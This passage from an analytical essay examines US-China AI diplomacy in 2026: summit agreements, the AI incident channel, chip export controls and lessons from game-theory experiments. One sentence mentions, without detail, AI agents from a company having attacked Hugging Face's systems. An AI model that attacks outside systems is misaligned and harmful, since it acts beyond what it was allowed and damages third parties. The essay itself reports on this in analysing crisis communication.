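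Leaders may not believe him in any case. Karl Mueller, in another of the essays, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to become invincible may attack the rival's data centres. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when nobody knows how far the others have got, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage, by contrast, argues that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. A fast race could also easily be secretive, since competitors have good reason to hide what they are doing.

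An agreement also has to survive changing circumstances. A government that sincerely promises restraint today may break the promise when it gains a lead or when a new leader takes over, and its rival knows this. Mueller concludes that inducements work best when the benefits continue over time and depend on good behaviour. He also warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments give more weight to actions than to words when the two conflict.

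### What Washington and Beijing announced in 2026

Before 2026, the United States and China had talked about AI but had not established a regular dialogue. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In July 2026, news emerged that the Trump administration wanted new talks. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the offer to American fear of losing the race. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. The same commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI regardless of how the talks went.

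Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists a new AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

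The White House's account, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical to Xinhua's on the dialogue and the channel. But the White House also announced that both sides would use President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence", while Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason not to assume that one side has accepted everything the other announces.

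Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

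The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

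Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made the most specific claim a day later. He told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has said how such an agreement would work.

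Keeping this promise would require little of either government, because few generals want a machine to start a major operation without them, at least in peacetime. The promise is also nearly impossible to check, because an attack looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it. And it concerns how armies use AI, so it would not slow the development of more capable systems.

### Chip controls on the day of the summit

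The United States was meanwhile trying to slow China down. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese developers cannot buy the best American chips, but they had been renting them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

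In the same interview, Bessent defended the policy, saying that keeping American developers ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that Chinese chips were probably many years behind. He insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting, with a brief hug, that left the dispute over chips and export controls unresolved.

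Vaynman and Volpe doubted in 2025 that chip controls could hold China back for long, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced competitive models despite them. The new rule may be more effective, because it also covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

In the restraint dilemma, chip controls are a way to get ahead by holding the other player back. A country with a two-year lead can use some of that time for safety, so an American official could argue that the controls make restraint easier. But this is true only if the country does use the time that way, and nothing in the November announcements committed the United States to slowing down. Beijing probably sees the controls as proof that Washington wants to win. Chinese commentators had predicted them in the summer and concluded that China should build its own chips and AI systems. If China succeeds, the United States will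 lose its lead and its easiest means of limiting Chinese training.

### Do the two governments behave like laboratory groups?

Some of the conditions that helped groups cooperate also exist between the US and China. They are the only two main players, they have to deal with each other for as long as both exist, and they talk. Trump and Xi will have met four times in 2026 if the meeting planned for mid-December in Miami goes ahead.

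In laboratory experiments, people who could talk almost always began by proposing that both sides cooperate, but neither Trump nor Xi is known to have proposed that both countries slow down. According to Berkowitz, Trump has described winning against China as his chief concern in AI. If he means it, the United States ranks winning above mutual restraint, so it is not in a perceptual dilemma. Xi has called for safeguards, but that does not prove China ranks mutual restraint above winning, since a country that is behind has the most to gain from a slowdown. Asking American and Chinese officials how they rank the outcomes and how they think the other side ranks them, in a survey like Plous's, would help settle which game the two governments are playing.

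The incident channel is perhaps the most useful result so far. In the Konstanz experiment, players who could not see each other's choices kept cooperating if they could discuss what had gone wrong. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether the US government had ordered the attack. The experiments on hawkish biases suggest that advisers would not have corrected a leader who assumed it had. A call from Washington could help if Washington knew what had happened inside a private company and Beijing believed the explanation.

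Unlike AI developers, states can also punish cheating without speeding up their own AI development. The United States can withhold chips, and China can withhold rare earths, metals used in many high-tech products. Such penalties encourage cooperation only if they depend on what the other side does. The United States did not publicly offer to lift the November rule in return for Chinese restraint, so the rule gave China no reason to hold back.

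Poor monitoring is a strong obstacle to an agreement, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. So is the fear of falling behind, which each government seems to attribute to the other. Inertia may be another. Groups at Ohio State were slower than individuals to leave mutual defection, and mostly changed their behaviour when they met a new opponent.

A new leader may have a similar effect on a state. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty less than three years later. Mueller expects both the United States and China to change leaders before AGI arrives, which could bring either a fresh start or the end of whatever the current leaders have agreed. Whether an agreement lasts through a change of leader depends partly on its form. The INF Treaty, which the US Senate had approved, remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved and under four new American presidents before a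 fifth withdrew from it. The understanding on military AI is not a treaty, so a successor could drop it without a formal withdrawal.
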